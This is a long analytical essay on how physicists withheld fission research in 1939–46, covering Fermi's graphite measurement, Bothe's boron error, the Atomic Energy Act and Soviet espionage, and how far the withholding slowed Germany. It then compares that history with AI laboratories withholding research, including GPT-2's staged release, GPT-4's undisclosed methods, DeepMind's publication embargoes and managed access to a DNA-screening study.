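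Tolman answered on 4 April that an article of this kind was the author's property, so neither the author nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. But he warned that something in the papers might violate the Espionage Act and said a prudent editor would seek advice. He recommended John Ruhoff, who was leading the project's declassification work. Garisto found nothing to show whether Tate contacted Ruhoff. Many of the papers appeared in the journal's April 1946 issue.

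Eighteen papers is few for nearly six years, which suggests that American physicists wrote few fission papers for the open literature once the review began and put most of their wartime results in government reports.

Two of the 18 had the same title, "Radioactive Element 94 from Deuterons on Uranium". Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl submitted the first in January 1941. They had bombarded uranium with deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) and produced neptunium, some of which decayed into what they suspected was element 94. In March, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy submitted the second, which confirmed that it was element 94. Both letters appeared more than five years after they were submitted.

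The authors seem to have kept their credit, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But this was an easy test of the held-paper scheme, because no rival published the discovery of plutonium during the war, while the journal held their letters. McMillan had also published his discovery of neptunium openly in 1940. A prize for two eminent scientists is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt someone like Herbert Anderson, who withheld a doctoral thesis before he had a reputation.

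Results that belonged to the government could take far longer to be released. Fermi taught a course on neutron physics at Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945. Officials released the first part of the lecture notes in September 1946 but kept the part on chain reactions secret until 1962. That part was more sensitive than most of what Tate was holding, so the comparison isn't exact. Esposito found that the lectures had left America despite the secrecy. Anthony French, a young British physicist who attended, wrote up his own notes on the whole course in June 1947, after returning to Britain.

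### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While Tate and Condon were corresponding, Congress was deciding whether physicists would again have the choice that Tolman described. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill in December 1945 that would have left basic research free and restricted only related technical information. The two were hard to separate, and one witness told the senators that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States made Congress more interested in control than in openness.

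Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a legal category, Restricted Data, covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and generating power from it. The only exceptions were data that a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, decided to release. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death.

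Nuclear information that fits the Act's definition is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Officials decide only whether nuclear information fits the definition and whether to release it. If the Act had been in force in February 1940, Szilard's reactor paper would have been Restricted Data as he wrote it, and he could not lawfully have threatened to publish it.

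The Act also made it illegal to give Restricted Data to any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and whose report had persuaded Bush that one could be built.

Wellerstein describes an early test of the law's reach. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, set out to show that any competent physicist could work out how it functioned. Using the Smyth Report and prewar literature, they wrote a book manuscript that described implosion, in which the core of a bomb is squeezed from all sides until it can sustain a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, which was still secret.

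The authors voluntarily sent the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised the department to make no comment, since asking for particular cuts would show the authors which parts were right. But Groves insisted that the authors remove the section on bomb design, and they agreed. The government could then object to the book, but it had no clear legal power over scientists who had never worked for the project.

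The new commission took over the case in January 1947. If the deleted section was Restricted Data, cutting it from the book was no longer enough, and officials would have to find every copy of the original manuscript. The authors had already sent out 30 or 40 copies.

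## Judging whether the withholding worked

The commission's officials at least knew which manuscript they were looking for and roughly how many copies existed. It is much harder to find out whether holding back a paper in 1940 kept anything from Germany. The answer depends on whether papers stopped appearing, whether rival countries then lacked the knowledge, and whether they would have built something different with it.

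American papers on fission mostly stopped appearing, but useful data still got out. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940, the year Fermi withheld his own carbon result. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) includes a 1944 article by Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, who cited a 1941 *Physical Review* paper for the rate at which carbon scatters neutrons. At least one member of the German project therefore had access to American physics a year after Breit's review began.

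### What rivals knew, and when

Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of what its physicists knew. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) similarly calls the lack of a German bomb "not strong evidence" about whether the Germans knew of the American project. He reasons that they might have known something and not believed it, or not told the right people.

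A better test is to compare when each country had a particular idea. Most of these dates come from Ord, and the account of the German work on carbon comes from Park and colleagues.

| Withheld result | Americans or British | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | April 1940 | Predicted in December 1939, but a measurement in January 1941 seemed to refute it | Published in 1940 |
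| A reactor works best with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator | July 1939 | First tried in February 1945 | 1943, after a hint from spies |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | July 1940 | March 1943, from spies |
| A bomb needs fast neutrons and fairly pure uranium-235 | February 1940 | Apparently never considered | Worked out independently |

The Germans had Turner's plutonium idea about two months after he did, and a month after the *Physical Review* printed the neptunium letter. The letter might have helped them, though Ord thinks nobody who could have used it noticed it at the time. They had produced neptunium themselves by May 1941. They also looked for plutonium, but their neutron source was too weak to make a detectable amount. So for most of the war they had Turner's idea but lacked the equipment to use it.

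The arrangement of the uranium, in a lattice of lumps, stayed secret for much longer. Szilard had described it in the reactor paper that he threatened to publish in 1940. German physicists mostly built their experimental reactors from alternating layers, which Ord says undoubtedly slowed them down. When they tried a lattice, they came very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium. After spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they reconsidered and found the lattice almost immediately.

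Quist says the carbon paper was probably the most important one the Americans withheld, but judging by these dates, Szilard's reactor paper has at least as good a claim. The effect of withholding it is still uncertain, because the Germans might have overlooked it even if it had been published, as they seem to have overlooked the Soviet graphite data.

### How Bothe measured carbon

The usual argument that withholding the carbon result worked starts from the German physicists' own measurement. They got too high a figure for carbon's neutron absorption, gave up on graphite, and spent the war short of heavy water. If Fermi had published, the argument goes, they would have found their mistake. Weart thinks this might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

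Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen made the measurement in January 1941. They did it as follows:

1. They built a sphere of graphite blocks 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle, and lowered the sphere into a tank of water.
2. Some neutrons escaped, slowed down in the water and drifted back into the graphite. Bothe and Jensen compared readings with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere, which blocked these returning neutrons, to find out how many there were.
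3. They found 36 per cent more returning neutrons at 50 centimetres from the centre than at 6 centimetres. If carbon absorbed as little as the theorist Werner Heisenberg had predicted, the difference should have been about 11 per cent.
4. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash, to see whether impurities were absorbing the missing neutrons.

From the third step they calculated the diffusion length, ℓ, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. It came to 36 centimetres instead of the expected 61. The absorption cross-section is then

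σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛℓ²),

where *N* is the number of atoms in a cubic centimetre and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering. Because ℓ is squared, a diffusion length about 40 per cent shorter than expected meant roughly three times the absorption. Bothe and Jensen got 9.2 millibarns for the graphite (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres), compared with Heisenberg's 3 for carbon.

If impurities explained the difference, the ash should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons passing through it, but it absorbed only 7 per cent. Bothe and Jensen therefore blamed the carbon itself and put its absorption at 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a graphite reactor could not work if the carbon's absorption was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

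The graphite contained about seven boron atoms for every million carbon atoms. Boron absorbs about 200,000 times as many slow neutrons per atom as carbon does, so this was enough to add 4.3 millibarns to carbon's true absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns. Most of the boron escaped as vapour when Bothe and Jensen burned the graphite, so they could not find it in the ash.

This was a reasonable mistake. A colleague had examined a sample of similar graphite and found no boron. Bothe also reasoned that an impurity that had survived a furnace at 2,400°C would not boil away in a much cooler fire. Nobody fully understood why boron does until the 1950s. Fermi had run into the same problem two weeks earlier, when he burned some American graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating, but a physicist at National Carbon, which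 had tested the same graphite for boron, told him that such a loss would be small.

Fermi's own figure for carbon, which Pegram asked him to keep secret, was 3.0 millibarns. That is very close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly an accident, because errors in his method cancelled the effect of impurities. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Both they and Bothe used a scattering cross-section about a fifth too low.

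### Whether the mistake decided anything

Heisenberg did much to spread the story that Bothe's mistake had kept Germany from building a graphite reactor. In a 1967 interview he said that air between the blocks had absorbed neutrons. Park and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation and found that even 1 per cent of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, nearly twice what Bothe measured.

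They also found that several German physicists knew about boron. In March 1940, before Fermi had finished his measurement, Georg Joos at Göttingen told the army that carbon was the most promising moderator and boron its most dangerous impurity. He had tried to remove the boron with a powerful electric current and failed. Carbon made from sugar was pure enough, and he suggested making a few kilograms for tests. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, who had worked with Joos, found boron in the graphite that Bothe had used and suggested that some of the boron had been lost when the graphite was burned.

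The army knew this when it reviewed the project in February 1942. In its report, it acknowledged the boron and said that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure. It rejected graphite anyway, because it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". So the army already knew the main thing it could have learned from Fermi's paper.

Park and colleagues think that decision was rational. The cleanest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that was left. After the defeat outside Moscow in December 1941, the army would support uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future.

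The Americans had better materials, but barely enough of them. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, Bothe's graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 5.5 for the worst American grade and 4.1 for the graphite made for the first reactor. Most of that improvement came from an unusually pure coke from one oil company in Pennsylvania. In May 1942 a test with graphite made from this coke gave a *k* of 0.995, just below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The government then took over the largest manufacturer's production capacity to get 250 tons of better graphite by the end of the year.

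This is strong evidence that Germany could not have copied the American reactor in 1942. It is weaker evidence about 1940 and 1941, when German physicists still had time to look for other sources of carbon. If they had read in the summer of 1940 that four tons of commercial graphite had shown an absorption cross section of only 3 millibarns, they would have had a reason to doubt Bothe's measurement as soon as he made it. By March 1942 hardly anyone was still considering carbon, and Hanle wrote that month that better boron measurements would be worthwhile only if someone was.

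Germany's own secrecy also helped keep the mistake from being corrected. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. In his 1944 article, three years after Hanle had found the boron, Bothe conceded that his test might have missed "tiny amounts of boron".

Heavy water was a defensible choice. Höcker calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon for the same amount of uranium. The Germans had captured the Norwegian plant that made it and were expanding production from 20 litres a year to a tonne, with plans for several more. The Allies then repeatedly sabotaged the plant and destroyed its stocks, which probably did more to keep Germany from building a reactor than withholding the paper on carbon did.

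Withholding the carbon result also had a disadvantage for the Allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and Weart writes that the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice. The British had made their own incorrect measurement of graphite, and the Americans told them about the error only later.

### What the French neutron count started

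Withholding failed most plainly when French physicists published their paper of 22 April 1939. According to Weart, the paper led George Thomson in Britain to decide to warn his government. In Germany, it led Joos to write to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg to write independently to the War Office. Weart says it may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists, who wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time.

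The Germans moved quickly. By 29 April officials had held a secret meeting on fission, which led to a first "uranium club" under the Reich Research Council. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* describes this club as not very effective. The army later started a secret project. It had reason to listen to Harteck's warning because he was already its consultant on chemical explosives.

The French publication mattered more in Germany than in Britain. Germany already had an army project when the war began, and news of German uranium research then alarmed the Americans and gave them a reason to work faster. British officials had largely stopped worrying by the outbreak of war, and the British effort that led to the bomb began with Frisch and Peierls's secret memorandum in 1940. MIRI's claim that the French publication "caused multiple world powers to initiate nuclear weapons programs" is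 therefore too strong for Britain.

It is hard to say how much longer German physicists would have waited to approach their government about fission if Joliot had agreed to the pact not to publish. A more accurate count of the neutrons released per fission would have been lower than the Paris one, and so less exciting. But German physicists already knew from the first French note that fission released neutrons, so they had good reason to count them too.

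### What Soviet physicists learned from silence

Soviet physicists had learned a lot from the open literature before the Americans stopped publishing. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov proposed military uses of atomic energy in a letter to the Soviet defence commissar. He drew on recent research, most of it published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction was possible (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

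Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, drew a different conclusion from the missing papers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence reports had confirmed the Western project.

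Americans had also failed to respond to Flerov's discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's site, quotes Igor Golovin, a supporter of Kurchatov's work, who said this silence was "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that the Americans were developing a bomb. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and says it came from the disappearance of prominent scientists' names. A later date fits Flerov's letters better, though someone else may have noticed earlier.

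Soviet leaders already had better evidence than Flerov's letter by the time he wrote it. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence reports received after the German invasion of June 1941 had increased the Kremlin's interest in its nuclear scientists. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, sent a summary of the British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The absence of fission papers from the journals probably helped to confirm what the spies had reported.

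Breit's committee could have made the silence less obvious by letting more harmless papers through, but this would not have made up for the papers that physicists stopped writing when they left for war work. Ord doubts there was any realistic way to hide the absence of those papers.

A deletion can attract attention in the same way. The first version of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor shuts down. The sentence was supposed to stay secret, so officials removed it from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

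### What the spies carried

Soviet spies learned in March 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. By 1945 the spies were sending detailed designs for the implosion bomb. Estimates of the time the spying saved the Soviet Union usually range from one to two years.

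Ord concludes that key ideas leaked from the American and British projects roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, but by his own dates the Soviet Union took nearly three years to learn about plutonium. He also notes that the Soviet Union was an ally at the time and had unusually good spy networks, and that Germany seems to have learned little by spying.

This evidence mostly concerns government secrecy. None of the spies Ord names was a journal editor or one of Breit's reviewers, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone stole a held paper from the *Physical Review*. But spies limited what the reviewers could achieve. The journal did not print its letters on plutonium until 1946, three years after Moscow had learned about plutonium from other sources.

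### How long a secret can last

Spying aside, a withheld result remains secret only until someone else finds it. The time until a rival has the result anyway is the lead time. Suppose there are *m* rivals, each of whom would take *T* months on average to find the result, working independently and with the same chance of success every month. Each rival's chance in a given month is about 1/*T*, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about *m*/*T*. On average the first discovery comes after

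*T*/*m* months.

If *T* is 12 months and there are four rivals, the secret lasts three months on average. The chance that none of the *m* rivals has found it after *t* months is e^(−*mt*/*T*), so the secret has a 37 per cent chance of lasting three months and a 2 per cent chance of lasting a year.

The lead averages three months if the first of the four rivals to find the result publishes it. If all four withhold it, each has to find it alone, and the lead over any one of them averages 12 months. So Szilard's request that Britain and France withhold their results could have lengthened the lead over Germany, because Germany would not have learned from them anything they found first.

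The plutonium idea shows that rivals can take very different amounts of time to reach the same idea. Germany had it after two months, Britain by early 1941, and the Soviet Union only after nearly three years, with help from spies. Nobody could have known in May 1940 which of these intervals to use for *T*.

*T* also changes with what people already know. Physicists began splitting uranium in 1934 without knowing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody proved it until December 1938. Several physicists then thought of a chain reaction within about a week of learning about fission. A single paper can therefore shorten every rival's search at once. The model does not allow for this because it treats discoveries as independent.

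Ord remarks that once physicists had a bad measurement of graphite, it was hard for them to see that they needed to repeat it. After January 1941, most of the German project thought it already had the result and had stopped looking for it. In that situation, withholding Fermi's figure could do more than withholding a result does on average, but the Americans did not know that Bothe had made a mistake and could not have planned on it.

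### What the historians conclude

Weart gives the most favourable verdict. He says the 1939 effort "failed disastrously", but he thinks the withholding of 1940 came in time and that "late may be far better than never". Writing in 1976, he relied on the version of the graphite story that Park and colleagues have since challenged. His case that withholding Turner's paper helped is weaker too, because the Germans had the paper's idea by July 1940.

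Wellerstein cares less about the particular papers. He told Grace that the self-censorship of 1939 failed, but it got physicists thinking seriously about weapons and secrecy, and produced their first serious system for reviewing publications for security. He considers the campaign for self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution, more important than the patent or the letter to Roosevelt. The review system lasted, but whether that counts as success depends on your view of the permanent secrecy that followed.

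According to MIRI's summary of her study, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". She adds that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Park and colleagues' work supports her second point, since coke and the army's priorities were among those reasons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and describes Ord as more sceptical of secrecy than Grace. Grace and Ord were largely judging different things, so a reader could accept both conclusions. Grace asked whether scientists who withheld papers slowed Germany, while Ord's scepticism comes mainly from how much information Soviet spies took from a government project.

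No one can observe what Germany would have done with the withheld papers. Ord calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment" because five countries tried to build one during the war, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of withholding papers. The countries differed in money, materials, scientists and distance from the fighting, as well as in what they knew.

For a published paper to have mattered, German physicists would have had to notice Fermi's result, believe it over Bothe's, find clean enough carbon, and persuade the army to pay for a reactor. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Park and colleagues' evidence suggests that finding the carbon and persuading the army each had less than an even chance.

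Even 6 per cent could have justified withholding the paper. In the earlier worked example, a German bomb does 200 units of harm and six months' delay does 1. Someone who puts the danger at 50 per cent would expect withholding to bring a benefit of 0.5 × 0.06 × 200, or 6 units. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent would expect a benefit of 0.12 units, which is less than the harm from delay, and should publish. These calculations use only what a person might have believed in 1940, when Fermi and Pegram knew nothing about the boron in Bothe's graphite or the German army's shortage of coke. They could have been right to withhold the carbon result even if, as now seems likely, withholding it made little difference to what Germany built.

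## How AI laboratories came to withhold research, and for what reasons

Fermi and Pegram had no product that depended on the carbon figure. A company that withholds AI research may be protecting the public, its own revenue or both, and it can give the same explanation in every case. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all withheld research since 2019. Their announcements are weak evidence of their reasons, but the details of what each company withheld and whom it still allowed to see it help in judging them.

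### What a laboratory can withhold

The American physicists of 1940 withheld papers, but an AI laboratory can withhold or release at least six things, and it often releases some while keeping others. Most of the examples below involve GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in 2019, or the transformer, the design that OpenAI based it on.

| What the laboratory withholds | Example | What someone who obtained it could do |
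|---|---|---|
| A finding | How much a model improves with more training data | Decide whether a line of research is worth the money |
| A method | The design of the transformer | Build a similar model, given skill and computers |
| Code | GPT-2's training program | Build it with less work and fewer mistakes |
| Training data | The 8 million web pages in GPT-2's dataset | Train a comparable model without collecting the text |
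| Model weights | The 1.5 billion numbers that GPT-2 learned in training | Run the model, or alter it, without training it |
| Access | Permission to use a model on the company's computers | Use the model until the company ends the permission |

Of the things AI laboratories withhold, findings and methods most resemble a physics paper of 1940. Fermi's carbon measurement was a finding, and Szilard's lattice of uranium lumps was a method. Each could be described in a few pages, and a physicist who heard about it in conversation could have used it, though he would still have had to find the graphite and build the reactor.

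Model weights are more like a finished reactor that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Someone who has them can use them without understanding how the developer produced them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of weights and of "algorithmic secrets" (methods) as separate research questions. A thief has to copy a large file to steal weights, but an employee can take a method to a new job just by remembering it.

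In September 2026 Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google could later widen that group, shrink it or withdraw access altogether. Journals have no good equivalent, because an editor cannot recall a printed paper.

AI companies used to publish important methods freely. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit 2017), a post on Google's research blog, explained a new model design and reported that it beat earlier kinds of model at translation. Less than two years later, OpenAI, which became one of Google's main competitors, used that design to build GPT-2.

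### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety research would become more important. The charter gave no threshold for stopping publication and did not mention commercial reasons for secrecy.

OpenAI quoted this passage when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more, but it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing.

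OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. It withheld the full version, the training code and the dataset. It had published roughly what the physicists of 1940 withheld, and it acknowledged that a skilled reader could work out how to build GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first, to give the AI community time to discuss the implications, and it promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

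OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this staged release, in which the developer uses the time between versions to study risks and benefits. Outside research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the full model before its public release.

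By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its lead over a capable laboratory was at most about six months. But no one had yet publicly released a full-size model. The AI company Hugging Face had decided not to release the large version, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of its own model, Grover.

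OpenAI got more cooperation from these groups than Szilard got from Paris, and without a formal pact. One likely reason is that they had less to lose. Joliot would have had to give up publishing his result, whereas the Grover team could describe its model, take credit for it and withhold only the weights.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Other developers had already released larger models by then. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway, to provide a complete example of a staged release.

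OpenAI also reported what it had learned in nine months:

- In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August.
- Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.
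- The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The last finding is weak evidence either that the fear was exaggerated or that the withholding worked. Holding back the last version can't have prevented much misuse, because anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 had been able since August to download a version that people found almost as convincing. And GPT-2 was unreliable, while OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable.

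Critics objected to how OpenAI handled the announcement. The digital-rights group EFF wrote in February 2019 that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not the decision to withhold was correct, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A laboratory that calls its own model too dangerous to release also advertises it, a benefit Szilard could not have had because he wanted nobody to know there was anything to withhold.

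Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a different justification. He said the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create its own if none existed. On that view, withholding GPT-2 was partly practice, and could be worthwhile even if the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

### From withholding models to withholding methods

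The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, turned this discussion into six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and discuss those consequences openly. Research leaders should review consequences early in a project and commend people who point out harmful ones. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered consequences, and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

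The last recommendation resembles what Breit's committee did. Reviewers from several fields would look for a way to publish a risky paper, perhaps by redacting part of it or giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership warned them not to rely on the author's own account of the risks, since authors who expected to lose a publication would hide the serious ones. It also recognised that a rival might publish first while a paper was under review, the same worry that Szilard's scheme for held papers was meant to address.

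But Breit could cover almost all of American physics through a few editors, and no editor in AI has the reach that John Tate had. The Partnership noted that researchers also publish through preprints, blog posts and open-source code, which reach readers without review. It also had no power over companies. It acknowledged that companies might have legitimate safety reasons for withholding some research, but said this was difficult to distinguish from protecting proprietary technology.

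OpenAI gave a clear example of that difficulty in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, left out the model's size and architecture, the training hardware, computing power and method, and how the dataset was assembled. OpenAI cited both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. It said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

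Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected this to change.

In 2019 OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 but kept the full model from the public, which made sense if it feared that members of the public would misuse it. In 2023 it did the reverse with GPT-4, selling access to the model and withholding the method. Withholding the method does little to stop a customer from misusing the model, but it makes it harder for another laboratory to build one. A company might want that for safety, if it thinks other developers would be careless or that a race would be dangerous. It would also want that if it were only trying to stay ahead.

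Two years later, the reported reasons at Google DeepMind were mostly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the laboratory had tightened its publication rules with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

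According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises the same reporting, the company also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. It is hard to think of a safety reason for withholding the unfavourable comparisons, though a flaw in a competitor's model can justify a short delay while the competitor fixes it.

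All this comes from unnamed current and former staff. But in January 2026 Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* said that companies in general were withholding research they might once have shared, and that this was slowing the exchange of ideas that had helped the field grow.

Laboratories that keep their methods secret still publish some of their findings. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI left out how it had built the model but gave the model's scores on a range of exams and standard tests.

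Rivals can learn from scores like these how capable a model is, but not how to build one. But findings can be influential even without methods. The French neutron count of April 1939 contained no design for a bomb, yet physicists in Britain and Germany went to their governments after reading it. A company that publishes its results and withholds its methods may be giving rivals a reason to work faster, even if it gives them little help.

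### Managed access to a study of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether someone could use openly available AI tools to redesign a known toxin so that this software would miss it. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, this question led to a study. The researchers found that the danger was real and published their paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

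Before that, they had kept the problem confidential while people worked on a remedy. Microsoft says they took this practice from cybersecurity, where researchers who find an unknown flaw in a program keep quiet until its developers have distributed a fix. The contributors named in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* include people from two competing DNA manufacturers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and from organisations that work on screening, so the competitors learned about the weakness together, before the public did.

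The authors published the general finding and withheld the more sensitive data and code. They did not keep the decision about who could see these for themselves. They gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving his or her identity, institution and purpose.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate.
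3. A successful applicant signs an agreement on how to use the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
4. IBBIS provides the material appropriate to the request, since the authors sorted it into tiers according to how dangerous it was.

The plan also allows IBBIS to release the material once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Breit's subcommittee circulated withheld papers to a limited number of people too, but it had no application process, and it helped to know Breit. An application process can also be unfair, but it at least lets rejected applicants know whom to ask.

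IBBIS is not completely independent of the study, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, contributed to it. The committee therefore has someone who understands the material, but a contributor's employer controls access to that material. It is still more independent than a committee inside Microsoft would be.

Managed access suits this study partly because those who most needed the details, DNA manufacturers and screening companies, were relatively few and easy to identify. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) want developers to treat some AI tools similarly. They argue that vetting users makes illegitimate use less likely and gives the developer a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

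### Four tests of motive

An outsider can't see why a company withheld a result, but can often find out whether rivals or other specialists received it privately, whether the company set an end date for withholding it, whether anyone outside the company reviewed the decision, and whether the company lost anything by it.

| Test | American physicists, 1940 | OpenAI with GPT-2, 2019 | Google DeepMind, as reported in 2025 |
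|---|---|---|---|
| Private sharing | A limited number of fission researchers could see withheld papers | Four university groups studied the full model | None reported |
| End date | None, only a promise to publish eventually | A public review after six months | Six months for "strategic" papers |
| Outside review | Breit's subcommittee, drawn from several institutions | Partners gave evidence, but OpenAI decided | None reported beyond the company's own staff |
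| Cost | Authors went without publications and risked their priority | Small, since OpenAI published the paper and gained publicity | Small for the company, larger for its researchers |

The physicists do well on three of the tests but fail the one about an end date, which DeepMind passes. They could not have named a date because nobody knew when the war would end, and a company's fixed embargo may only reflect how long it expects its advantage to last. A more useful test is what condition would end the withholding. Breit would release papers when the danger had passed, and Microsoft's collaborators waited for better screening, but DeepMind's six-month embargo has no obvious connection with whether a paper on generative AI is dangerous.

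A better test of motive is whether withholding research requires a sacrifice, though it matters who makes it. A DeepMind scientist who has to wait six months to publish a paper may lose the credit for it, as Herbert Anderson might have when he held back his thesis. Anderson agreed to the sacrifice, and no employer of his made money from it. If staff make the sacrifice and the company keeps the benefit, we can infer very little from it about the company's motive.

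OpenAI let outsiders study GPT-2, explained its fears and released everything but the full dataset within nine months, which makes it unlikely that it was protecting a commercial secret. But it kept the final decision about release for itself and lost little by waiting. The evidence fits Clark's account of the delay as an experiment better than it fits the explanation that the model was gravely dangerous or that OpenAI was seeking profit.

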